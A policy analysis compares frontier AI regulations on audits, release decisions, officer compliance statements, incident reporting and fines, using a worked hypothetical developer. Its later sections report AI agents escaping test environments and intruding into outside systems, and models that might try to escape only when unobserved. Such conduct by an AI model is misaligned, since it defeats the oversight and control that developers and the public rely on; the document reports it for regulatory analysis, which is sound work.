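The FRONTIER Act would add a federal compliance audit for large developers and an adequacy assessment for very large ones. The audit shares much of its wording with the Illinois audit but is narrower, because it covers only the safety plan. The auditor would get timely access to staff and systems as well as documents, and would learn more from interviewing the engineer who ran a test than from reading the engineer's report. The bill is unclear about which version of the audit report the Under Secretary of Commerce would see. One clause provides a redacted report, but another requires the company to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

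Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the developer's plan, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' text defines this as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

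This gives the IVO a standard, which the Illinois auditor lacks, but the standard is difficult to apply. An IVO would have to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of a disaster, and the bill leaves the method to regulations and to each IVO's proposals. The test also allows a more useful model to carry more risk, even though the people who benefit may not be the people in danger.

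The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months. Suppose it sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary on 1 March. The developer has until 15 March to reply with the corrective actions it has taken or plans to take. The IVO then has a week, until 22 March at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough. By 31 March the developer must send its own account to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the assessment.

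If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model. A developer that disagreed with an IVO's advice would have to send the IVO's critical opinion to the Under Secretary, and the regulations might also require the developer to act. The public would see the advice in the redacted assessment, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the later opinion.

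To get a license, an organization would have to submit a plan describing its methods, how it will keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that misled the government about its methods, failed to follow them in a way that mattered, lost its independence, or neglected its duties under the Act. An IVO could also lose its license if technology made its methods obsolete.

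An IVO also risks revocation if a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard. It can defend itself by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This defense gives IVOs a strong reason to look for problems, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness. A developer could easily miss the few important recommendations in such a long list.

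An IVO's main risk would be losing its license, because victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. That protection is generous, but few organizations would do this work if one mistake could lead to billions of dollars in claims.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the example developer would have the audit, which it passes. It is too small to need an IVO, so it would not have the assessment that it fails.

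### Government testing before release

The federal government also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The arrangement dates from the Biden administration, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions' *Trump Signs AI Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2026) reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, has said the center has completed more than 40 such evaluations. That source gets the date of the order wrong, so the number should be treated with some caution.

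An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 created a second voluntary scheme, which concentrates on hacking. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop benchmarks for deciding which models qualify. The benchmarks are classified. The developer of a qualifying model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", who get it early partly to help protect critical infrastructure. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that the government had considered a 90-day window. The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

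Thirty days of government access would be hard for the example developer to schedule. If it gave the model to trusted partners on 15 September 2027, two weeks before public release, the full 30 days would have to start on 16 August, the day the company begins its own testing. Any safeguards it added in September would come too late for most of the government's tests. The developer also couldn't work out in advance whether its model qualified, because it can't see the benchmark.

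Little is public about how the government has used the scheme since June. On August 3, the White House said it had finalized the framework, but it didn't release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On September 10, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still not public.

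Some of this should stay secret, because a published hacking benchmark would help attackers and let developers train for the test. Those reasons don't obviously apply to the start date or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Mondaq's note suggests that the scheme could become close to mandatory in practice, because a company that declined would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Secrecy may reduce that pressure, since customers can't hold a refusal against a company if they never hear about it.

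The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evidence, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. But because the government funds them, they would be better placed to catch a technical error by the NSA than to resist political pressure. The paper also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners.

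### Whether enough qualified people exist

One reason for outside checks is that a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has strong reasons to find it safe, and the staff who test it work for the managers who want to release it. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work, and compares it with the audits in the EU's Digital Services Act. Outsiders may also think of tests that the company didn't, but they aren't necessarily more careful. For example, an outside partner built the exercises in which Anthropic's models reached the real internet.

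The biggest practical problem may be a shortage of qualified people. An evaluator of biological risk, for example, must understand both AI models and biology, and be trustworthy enough to see dangerous results. Legislators seem to expect a shortage. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't require assessments until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on a client, and it would require a yearly report to Congress on how many IVOs exist and what keeps other organizations from becoming one. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the licensing rules took 180 days and the first license took another six months, assessments would become compulsory around January 2029. Virginia has enacted a law, S.B. 384, but according to DLA Piper it only tells officials to study whether a system of IVOs is feasible.

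Giving auditors deep access to a model also creates a security risk, because a thief could bribe or hack them. Illinois therefore lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and copying and require them to work on its premises. A company could use the same rules to make an audit useless. The FRONTIER Act guards against this better in its IVO assessments by requiring security rules to be "narrowly tailored" and the IVO to report any material limit on what it could see. Illinois requires only a description of the information the auditor reviewed, so a reader would have to notice what was missing.

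No one can judge the quality of the Illinois audits yet, because the first aren't due until 2028. The evidence from voluntary reviews is mixed. Outside evaluators often get only limited access to the models they test. METR did see important evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's AI research, but because of Anthropic's redactions, readers had to trust METR's judgment, which is still better than having to trust only Anthropic's.

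Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. Suppose an audit takes ten people three months, at $500,000 a year each. It would cost $1.25 million, or about 0.06% of the example developer's revenue last year. Illinois can fine a company at most $1 million the first time it fails to have an audit, which is less than the audit would cost. A company that cared only about money might therefore skip the first audit, though a later violation could cost it up to $3 million.

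The hardest problem to fix is that developers choose and pay their auditors. Illinois prohibits auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits fees that depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act copies both rules for compliance audits but leaves the details for IVOs to be set by regulation. These rules stop the crudest forms of influence, but a developer can still hire a more agreeable firm the next year. So few companies train frontier models that an auditor might have only three or four clients, and losing one would mean losing a quarter of its income or more. An IVO that must prove its independence from the AI industry would have the same problem, since AI companies would pay for its assessments.

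A state could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer. Illinois already has a way to collect the money, because it makes large developers pay a share of the cost of running the Act, but it would still have to find auditors.

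## Deciding on release and signing the compliance statement

By 10 September 2027 the example developer has finished its first round of tests, and its managers must decide whether to release the model on 1 October. In the water scenario, the company's own estimate is 0.2 extra successful attacks a year, which is within its plan's limit of 0.5. The estimate that allows for attackers sharing a way past the safeguards is 0.74, which exceeds the limit. Whether the company may release the model depends on whose test applies.

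### Four tests for release

| | S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | EU Code (voluntary) | FRONTIER Act (pending) | S.B. 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | No unreasonable risk that the model will cause or materially enable critical harm | Each systemic risk, and all of them together, acceptable under the company's own criteria, with a safety margin | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | None beyond the company's own plan |
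| Who applies it | The developer, then a court if the Attorney General sues | The developer, which gives its reasons to the AI Office | A licensed outside assessor, for very large developers only | The developer |
| Internal use | Same test | Same test | Same test | The plan must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company |
| If the model fails | No release, and no use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance | No further development, release or use until the risks are acceptable | The assessor recommends corrections | Depends on the plan |

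The California Legislature did not define "unreasonable" in S.B. 1047. In negligence cases, American courts often ask whether the burden of a precaution would have been less than the harm it was likely to prevent, and a California court might have started with that test. If a model posed an unreasonable risk, the developer could still have evaluated it, but staff could not have used it to write the company's software. The bill's June 5, 2024 draft would also have barred a developer from starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained.

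Under Commitment 4 of the EU Code, by Samwald and colleagues, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them. Its safety margin must account for errors in the tests and for attackers getting around safeguards. The company must also act if it can foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable. The same criteria apply to internal use, but the full assessment is not due until the model goes on the market. A company could therefore use a model internally for months based on lighter tests.

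The FRONTIER Act doesn't tie its benefits test to a release date. The assessor reports at least every six months, so a developer could release a model between reports. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives also doesn't automatically bar a model that fails the test. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

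S.B. 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model, and then to follow that description. The developer's obligation therefore depends on what it wrote. Its plan could set a numerical limit, such as 0.5, that the company must then respect, or promise only to "consider" the assessment results.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025. It prohibited deployment without safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which Michael Atleson of DLA Piper called "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The amended Act has no such prohibition. The original text was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, and MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026)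 reported on March 27 that the governor had signed the amendment. The prohibition may therefore have been in force for about a week, although Atleson thought nobody in the state government was treating the March date as real.

### The example developer's model under each test

Suppose one successful attack in 100 becomes a disaster that costs $2 billion, and customers gain $500 million a year from the model. Suppose also that the company could set up a team to find any shared way past the safeguards and close it within 30 days. The 30% chance of a shared method would then matter for one month instead of twelve, and the estimate would fall to

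0.2 + 0.3 × (30/365) × 1.8 = 0.24.

| Version of the model | Extra successful attacks a year | Expected damage from disasters a year | EU Code, with a limit of 0.5 | Benefits test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 2 | $40 million | Fails | Passes |
| Planned safeguards | 0.74 | $15 million | Fails | Passes |
| Planned safeguards and the new team | 0.24 | $5 million | Passes | Passes |

On these figures, the model passes the benefits test even with no safeguards, because $500 million is far more than $40 million. A real assessor would have to add other scenarios and might give a disaster more weight than its average cost. But the test is still flawed because it compares having the model with not having it, so a developer whose model already passes has no reason under the test to add a cheap safeguard.

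S.B. 1047's test would probably have given the company a reason to pay for the new team, which cuts the expected damage by about $10 million a year. If the team costs $3 million a year, the company would struggle to show that releasing the model without it was reasonable.

The EU Code is the strictest of the three in this case, but only because the company chose a strict limit. With a limit of 1, the planned safeguards would have been enough, though the AI Office could then have objected to the company's justification for that limit.

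The example developer sets up the team and tests it from 13 to 24 September, keeping the earlier results on what the model can do. The new estimate's weak point is its assumption that attackers find at most one shared method a year. If they found a new one every time the company closed the last, the figure would return to 2.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a large advance in hacking ability, and released it only to selected organizations. They were to use it to secure their own software, under a program called Project Glasswing. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

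The restricted release makes the most sense under a benefits test. Organizations that use the model to repair their software get much of its value, while most criminals get nothing unless they steal access. The EU Code's examples of safeguards include limiting access to vetted users and then gradually widening it.

The delay could help only for a limited time. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If other developers stayed on the trend, they would have reached the same level around November 2026. Defenders had about two months before the public release and perhaps five more before the ability became common.

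Under California law, a restricted release is still a release. S.B. 53 exempts outside access only when its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but these organizations were securing their own software, so a model report was due in April. The FRONTIER Act would let a company delay publishing the report when it deploys a model under confidentiality for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary of Commerce receives the report by the time of deployment.

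Anthropic's precautions focused on people who might misuse the model. Its audits before release missed the reckless behavior that Claude Mythos 5 later showed in cybersecurity tests. Sending dangerous requests to a weaker model does little to stop a model from attacking the wrong target during a permitted task.

### China, where officials decide

No American law required Anthropic to get approval for either release. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a provider to complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. This is formally a filing, but it works much like a license because officials decide before the launch. The provider sends its assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can test the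 service itself before passing the file to the national office.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from a national standards committee, set numerical pass marks for the assessment. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard with largely the same tests, replaced it in November 2025.

| What the assessor samples | Minimum sample | Pass mark in the 2024 document |
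|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Fixed samples of this size leave a company little room to choose a test that favors its model. If 88% of a model's answers are acceptable, it will score at least 90% on a random sample of 1,000 questions only about 3% of the time. The last row is also sensible, because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse everything.

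But the pass marks would be much too low for the risks in this report. If a model answers 5% of the requests it should refuse, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The Chinese tests mostly concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and individual rights, where one bad answer usually does limited damage. The Measures also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't cover internal use.

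Having officials decide on release removes the company's conflict of interest, but it gives the government control over what a model may tell people. It can also make it less clear who is responsible after an accident, because the company can point to the approval.

### The compliance statement in S.B. 1047

S.B. 1047 left the release decision with the company and would have made a senior officer answer for it. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed a statement of compliance for the Attorney General. It had to contain at least the following:

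- an assessment of the nature and size of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause or materially enable, with the outcome of the assessment the developer made before release
- an assessment of the risk that the developer could comply with its safety plan and still fail to prevent those harms
- a description of how the officer verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the testing that supported the statement, and contact information for any outsiders the company relied on.

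The second item is unusual because it would have required an officer to write down how the company's own plan might fail. Most compliance forms lead the signer to report that the rules were enough.

The statement was not a condition of release. The first one was due within 30 days of release or of the first use beyond training and testing, whichever came earlier. If the example developer's engineers began writing company software with the model on 27 September, the deadline would be 27 October, even though the public release came later. Further statements were due yearly, but only while the model stayed in commercial or public use, so a model used only inside the company might have needed only the first one.

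Another gap was that a developer that had filed a first statement for a model didn't need to file another when it released a derivative. If Fable 5 had counted as a derivative of Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have filed a statement after giving Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April. It then wouldn't have had to file anything new for the riskier public release of Fable 5 in June until the next yearly statement.

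The June 2024 draft was harsher. It required the same officer to send a yearly certification "under penalty of perjury" to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Perjury in California can lead to up to four years in custody, but it requires a statement that the person knows is false, so an officer who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it. The threat would still have made officers careful.

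The draft also let a developer claim an exemption before training by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that its model would not have hazardous capabilities or come close to having them. A developer that was wrong in good faith kept its protection if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. It is hard to see how a prosecutor could have proved that someone knew a prediction about an untrained model was false.

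The final bill dropped the perjury clause and the new agency, and added a required description of how the officer had verified compliance. This was arguably a good trade. An officer who has to list what they read can't easily sign without reading anything, whereas the threat of prosecution matters only if someone can prove what the officer knew. But the bill placed its duties on the developer and set no separate penalty for the officer, so the officer's personal responsibility was mostly reputational.

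### What enacted law has instead

No frontier AI law now in force in California or the EU requires a company officer to sign a statement that the company complied, and neither do the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027. Illinois's law does require a signature on the yearly audit, but from the lead auditor. New York's law lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services decide the form of the disclosure statement, and the office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It could perhaps add a signature line, but the company officer who signed would mainly be vouching for names, addresses and owners.

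The EU filing is more substantial. A signatory's Model Report must justify the decision to proceed and describe how the company made it, including whether outsiders such as governments influenced it. The EU Code treats an update to the report as confirmed once it has "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures", so someone has to approve it, but the company decides who. The Code doesn't require a signature.

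California relies mainly on its ban on false statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about how it implements or complies with its safety plan. Both rules exempt statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. New York and Illinois use almost the same words.

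Suppose that on launch day the example developer's chief executive tells a reporter, "Our model can't help criminals attack a water company," although the company's own tests show that it can. The statement may still be legal under S.B. 53, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks that people direct. If the chief executive adds, "We met every limit in our safety plan," when the real estimate was 0.74, the second part of the ban applies, because the plan covers the water scenario.

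The company would then argue that the chief executive believed the figure was 0.2. The exception requires that belief to be both sincere and reasonable. It was probably not reasonable if the team that attacks the model in testing had sent managers a memo about shared methods a month earlier. A company therefore can't protect itself just by keeping its executives ignorant, although proving what a reasonable executive would have known takes a long time.

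The FRONTIER Act's ban on inaccurate statements covers only the model report, so an interview would fall outside it. The developer must also have known that the statement was inaccurate. But the inaccuracy needn't be material, and conveying "a false impression" is enough.

A company can comply with a ban on false statements by saying less. California developers must disclose some information in the model report, but they don't have to state whether they followed their plans. S.B. 1047 would have required them to do so in a compliance statement. Any company could publish one voluntarily, but it would gain no legal benefit and would be liable for materially misleading claims in it.

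### A statement for the example developer

If S.B. 1047 were law, the example developer's chief technology officer could sign the statement below on 25 October 2027. The right-hand column lists what the officer should have seen before signing each line.

| Statement | What the officer should have seen |
|---|---|
| "We released the model on 1 October 2027. Our engineers had used it to write software since 27 September." | Access logs that show the first use outside training and testing |
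| "With our safeguards, we estimate that the model adds 0.24 successful attacks a year on water companies. Without them it would add 2. About one success in 100 could be a disaster. Our limit is 0.5." | The calculation, the evidence for each number, and written objections from any staff who thought the estimate too low |
| "The model solved 6 of 20 hacking tasks that would each take an expert about 40 hours. Our limit requires fewer than eight. A second team rebuilt the test, and the model solved seven." | Both teams' records, including crashed runs, and an explanation of why other companies' models score higher |
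| "We could follow our plan and still fail to prevent serious harm. Attackers might find new ways past our safeguards as fast as we close them. We put the chance of this at 10% over the next year." | The reasoning behind the 10%, and the result of a drill in which the team had to find and close a planted method |
| "We departed from our plan twice. The cyber test due on 9 May ran three days late, and the last round of safeguard tests took ten business days instead of 20." | The plan's schedule beside the actual dates, with a reason for each difference |
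| "I read the full risk assessment, questioned the heads of evaluation and red-teaming separately, and read 30 test transcripts that I chose at random. Our outside testers' contact details are attached." | The officer's own dated notes, and the outside testers' report before the company edited it |

The fourth line matters most. If there is a 10% chance that attackers always have a working method, the estimate for the water scenario rises from 0.24 to about 0.42. That is still under the limit, but a 15% chance would put the estimate just over it. An officer who sees this might decide to restrict the release for a few months or ask for a better safeguard. If the statement gave only the 0.24 estimate, readers could not tell how small the margin was.

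If 10% of the transcripts had a serious fault, such as a hidden refusal that lowered the score, the officer would miss it about 4% of the time after reading 30 of them. If only 1% had such a fault, the officer would miss it about 74% of the time. Reading 30 transcripts is therefore a check for widespread problems, and the officer has to rely on other people to find rare ones.

A cautious lawyer would replace the whole table with one sentence: "To the best of my knowledge, the company has complied in all material respects with its obligations." That sentence would be very hard to prove false, and nobody would learn anything from it. S.B. 1047's list of required contents gave some protection against this, but an officer could have satisfied each item with a vague paragraph.

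### What a signature adds

The main argument for requiring a signature is that it gives one person a reason to ask questions. In a large company, the evaluation team may assume that managers have read its warnings, while the managers assume that the team would object loudly if anything were seriously wrong. An officer who has to sign will want each team to confirm its part in writing first, which gives any team with doubts an obvious time to raise them.

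Accounting provides the best evidence on whether this works. After Enron and WorldCom reported false profits, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It makes the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company certify every annual and quarterly report. Among other things, they certify that to their knowledge the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

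Investors' reactions to certification were mixed. In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the top officers of several hundred large companies to swear to their companies' recent accounts. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 42 bank holding companies and found that their shares rose abnormally when the officers certified. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?*, studied a wider group of companies and found no significant reaction. A signature may reassure people more when a business is hard for outsiders to understand, as banks are. If so, signatures might also provide some reassurance about AI companies, but two studies of a single summer are thin evidence for that.

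Companies' behavior seems to have changed more clearly. Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, found that companies reported more cautiously after the Act and recognized losses more quickly than gains. But Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that managers manipulated earnings less through accounting estimates and more through real business decisions, such as cutting spending to reach a profit target.

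Neither study isolates the effect of the signature. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors and required outside audits of many companies' controls, and the scandals alone would have made executives more careful. Still, the shift that Cohen, Dey and Lys found is a useful warning that an AI company whose officer must vouch for its tests might choose easier tests, or keep a doubtful model in internal use, where less of the paperwork applies.

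The penalties are also hard to impose. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. Former finance chiefs of the company pleaded guilty and testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Certification is probably less effective for AI safety than for financial accounts. An officer who signs accounts can compare them with detailed accounting standards and an auditor's opinion. There is no comparable standard for how much risk a model is allowed to pose, so an officer at an AI company can vouch for facts, such as a test's date or score, much more confidently than for the conclusion that the model is safe. The signature may then certify only that the company followed a process, though outsiders could easily think it certifies more.

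Even so, certifying the facts has some value. When Anthropic first searched for models that had reached the internet, it missed a set of test transcripts. An officer who had to describe that search in a signed statement might have asked whether it was complete. If the officer and staff spend 200 hours on the statement at $500 an hour, it also costs only $100,000, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of an outside audit.

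S.B. 1047's choice of the chief technology officer as signer could have been better, because that officer usually oversees the people who built the model and may badly want to release it. The EU Code recommends giving the job of monitoring risk management to an executive who isn't responsible for research or products. That executive may know less about the model, so it would be sensible for both to sign.

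They should also sign before the release. By 30 September the example developer has everything in the right-hand column of the table, so meeting an earlier deadline would take a few days of two executives' time.

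## Keeping the documents current, and what follows a breach

The example developer released its model on 1 October 2027 with a six-month-old safety plan. It will probably want to change both the model and the plan over the next year.

### Updating the plan and the reports

Under the AGORA text of S.B. 53, a large developer must review its plan at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The example developer published its plan on 1 April 2027, so it must finish a review by 1 April 2028. It may conclude that nothing needs to change, and it doesn't have to publish the review. If it makes a material change at any time, it must publish the new plan and a justification within 30 days.

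Those 30 days could let a company release a model before telling the public that it has loosened its limit. Suppose that on 20 September 2027, with its estimate at 0.74 extra successful attacks a year, the company had raised its limit from 0.5 to 1. It could have released the model on 1 October and told the public about the new limit on 20 October. S.B. 53 doesn't make clear whether the old plan, still on the company's website, would have bound it on release day. A court might well hold the company to the published version, but the company could argue that the new limit already applied.

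S.B. 53 also doesn't define a material change. It doesn't require a company to keep old versions online or mark what changed, so anyone who wants to compare two versions needs a saved copy of the first. The FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, would define a material change as a significant one, for instance in how the company assesses or limits catastrophic risk. It would still allow 30 days for the justification.

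The EU Code has a faster schedule for model reports. A signatory must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something undermines its reasons for going ahead. The example developer's first update would be due by 1 April 2028.

In California, the developer's own plan explains when a modified model needs a new report. Suppose the example developer publishes its model's weights in March 2028. It could argue that the model hasn't changed and that no new report is due, although anyone who downloads the weights can now remove the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act handles this case better because its definition of a substantial modification includes releasing weights, letting customers fine-tune the model or adding a feature, if the change is significant enough to require a new risk assessment.

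California requires a developer to keep the unredacted text of a published document for five years, but only if the developer redacted part of it. The law doesn't mention the test records behind the document. If the example developer redacts its October 2027 report and sells the model until 2034, it could delete the unredacted text in October 2032, while customers are still using the model. S.B. 1047 would have required the developer to keep its plan and test records until 2039.

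### Summaries of internal-use risk

California's quarterly summaries must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. S.B. 53 doesn't set a date for the first summary, but the example developer's engineers began using the model on 27 September 2027, so around 27 December would be sensible. A company that wants another reasonable schedule only has to tell the Office of Emergency Services in writing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce would have to agree to the change.

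Because S.B. 53 asks for summaries of "any assessment," a company that made no assessment in a given quarter may have nothing to summarize, so how much the state learns depends on how often the company's plan calls for one. The law requires the office to review incident reports but not these summaries. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders can't check whether anyone has read them.

### What a reader can check after redaction

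A California developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The example developer's commitment to test for hacking ability might then look like this:

> The head of evaluations will run the 20-task cyber test (task descriptions removed because they would help attackers) when total training compute passes (four figures removed as trade secrets). If the model solves eight or more tasks, the chief security officer will stop training that day.

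A reader can still see that the test exists, what score stops training and who is responsible. The model report gives a score of six, so the reader can confirm that the final model was under the limit. But without the redacted compute figures and task descriptions, outsiders can't tell whether the company ran the earlier tests on time or whether the tasks were hard. Redacting the task descriptions is reasonable, but the case for redacting the compute figures is doubtful, since competitors would gain little from knowing when the company runs its tests.

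S.B. 53 has no procedure for challenging a redaction. The company doesn't send the full text to the state, so the Attorney General would probably have to obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy automatically. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could also ask the Under Secretary to decide within 30 days whether a redaction in an outside assessment of a very large developer was excessive.

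### Reporting incidents

| Law, bill or code | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| S.B. 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code (voluntary) | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
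| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | Safety incident | 72 hours |

According to Kodama and Chen, the EU Code also requires a signatory to send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days after that. California's form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

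The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" if a foreign state had done the same.

Even so, OpenAI probably didn't have to report the incident in California. S.B. 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, theft of a model's weights and loss of control, count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which suggests damage on a far larger scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but a model can escape through a software flaw without deceiving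 anyone. If OpenAI's model had hidden its escape from the company's monitors, the incident might have been reportable even though it happened during a test, because S.B. 53 exempts only tests designed to bring out deception.

The other texts cover more incidents. The intrusion would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, and the developer would have five days to report it. The FRONTIER Act drops the condition about death or injury, so any loss of control is reportable. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but a model that leaves its test environment and enters another company's network seems a clear case. S.B. 1047 covered a model acting without a user's request, but only if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did.

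*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the FRONTIER Act's wider definition because a developer could no longer fix the test environment and move on quietly. It also warns that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had fewer incidents to report because it trained models that don't try to escape, or because it accidentally trained models that try only when nobody is watching.

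The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find evidence in its own test transcripts of an intrusion by one of its models. Under most of these rules, a company that searches thoroughly will have more to report than one that doesn't look. California must publish its first yearly summary of reported incidents by January 1, 2027, and that summary could be almost empty after a year in which several developers' models broke into outside systems.

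### What a breach could cost

Suppose the example developer had released its model with the estimate at 0.74 and the limit still at 0.5, left the estimate out of its model report, and told customers that it had met every limit in its plan. California could treat this as three violations: breaking the plan, publishing an incomplete report and making a false statement. The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements covers only the model report, so there would be two violations under that bill. The table assumes that the federal duties already applied and that the violations lasted 92 days, from 1 October to 31 December.

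| Law or bill | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 (in force) | 3 violations × $1 million | $3 million |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 3% of $2 billion in worldwide turnover | $60 million |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | 2 violations × 92 days × $1 million | $184 million |
| S.B. 1047 (vetoed), first violation | 10% of $100 million in training compute | $10 million |
| S.B. 1047, later violation | 30% of $100 million in training compute | $30 million |

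These are maximums, and under S.B. 53 the actual amount depends on the violation's severity. The number of violations is also open to argument, since a company that missed all five of its planned cyber tests might have committed one violation or five. Only the FRONTIER Act counts each day separately, so under that act the two violations could cost $730 million over a full year.

In the EU, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. For refusing to give the AI Office information or access to a model, the maximum is 1% or €7.5 million, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). For the example developer, 1% would be $20 million. A company hiding a violation might prefer that fine to the larger one, although refusing would also draw more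 scrutiny.

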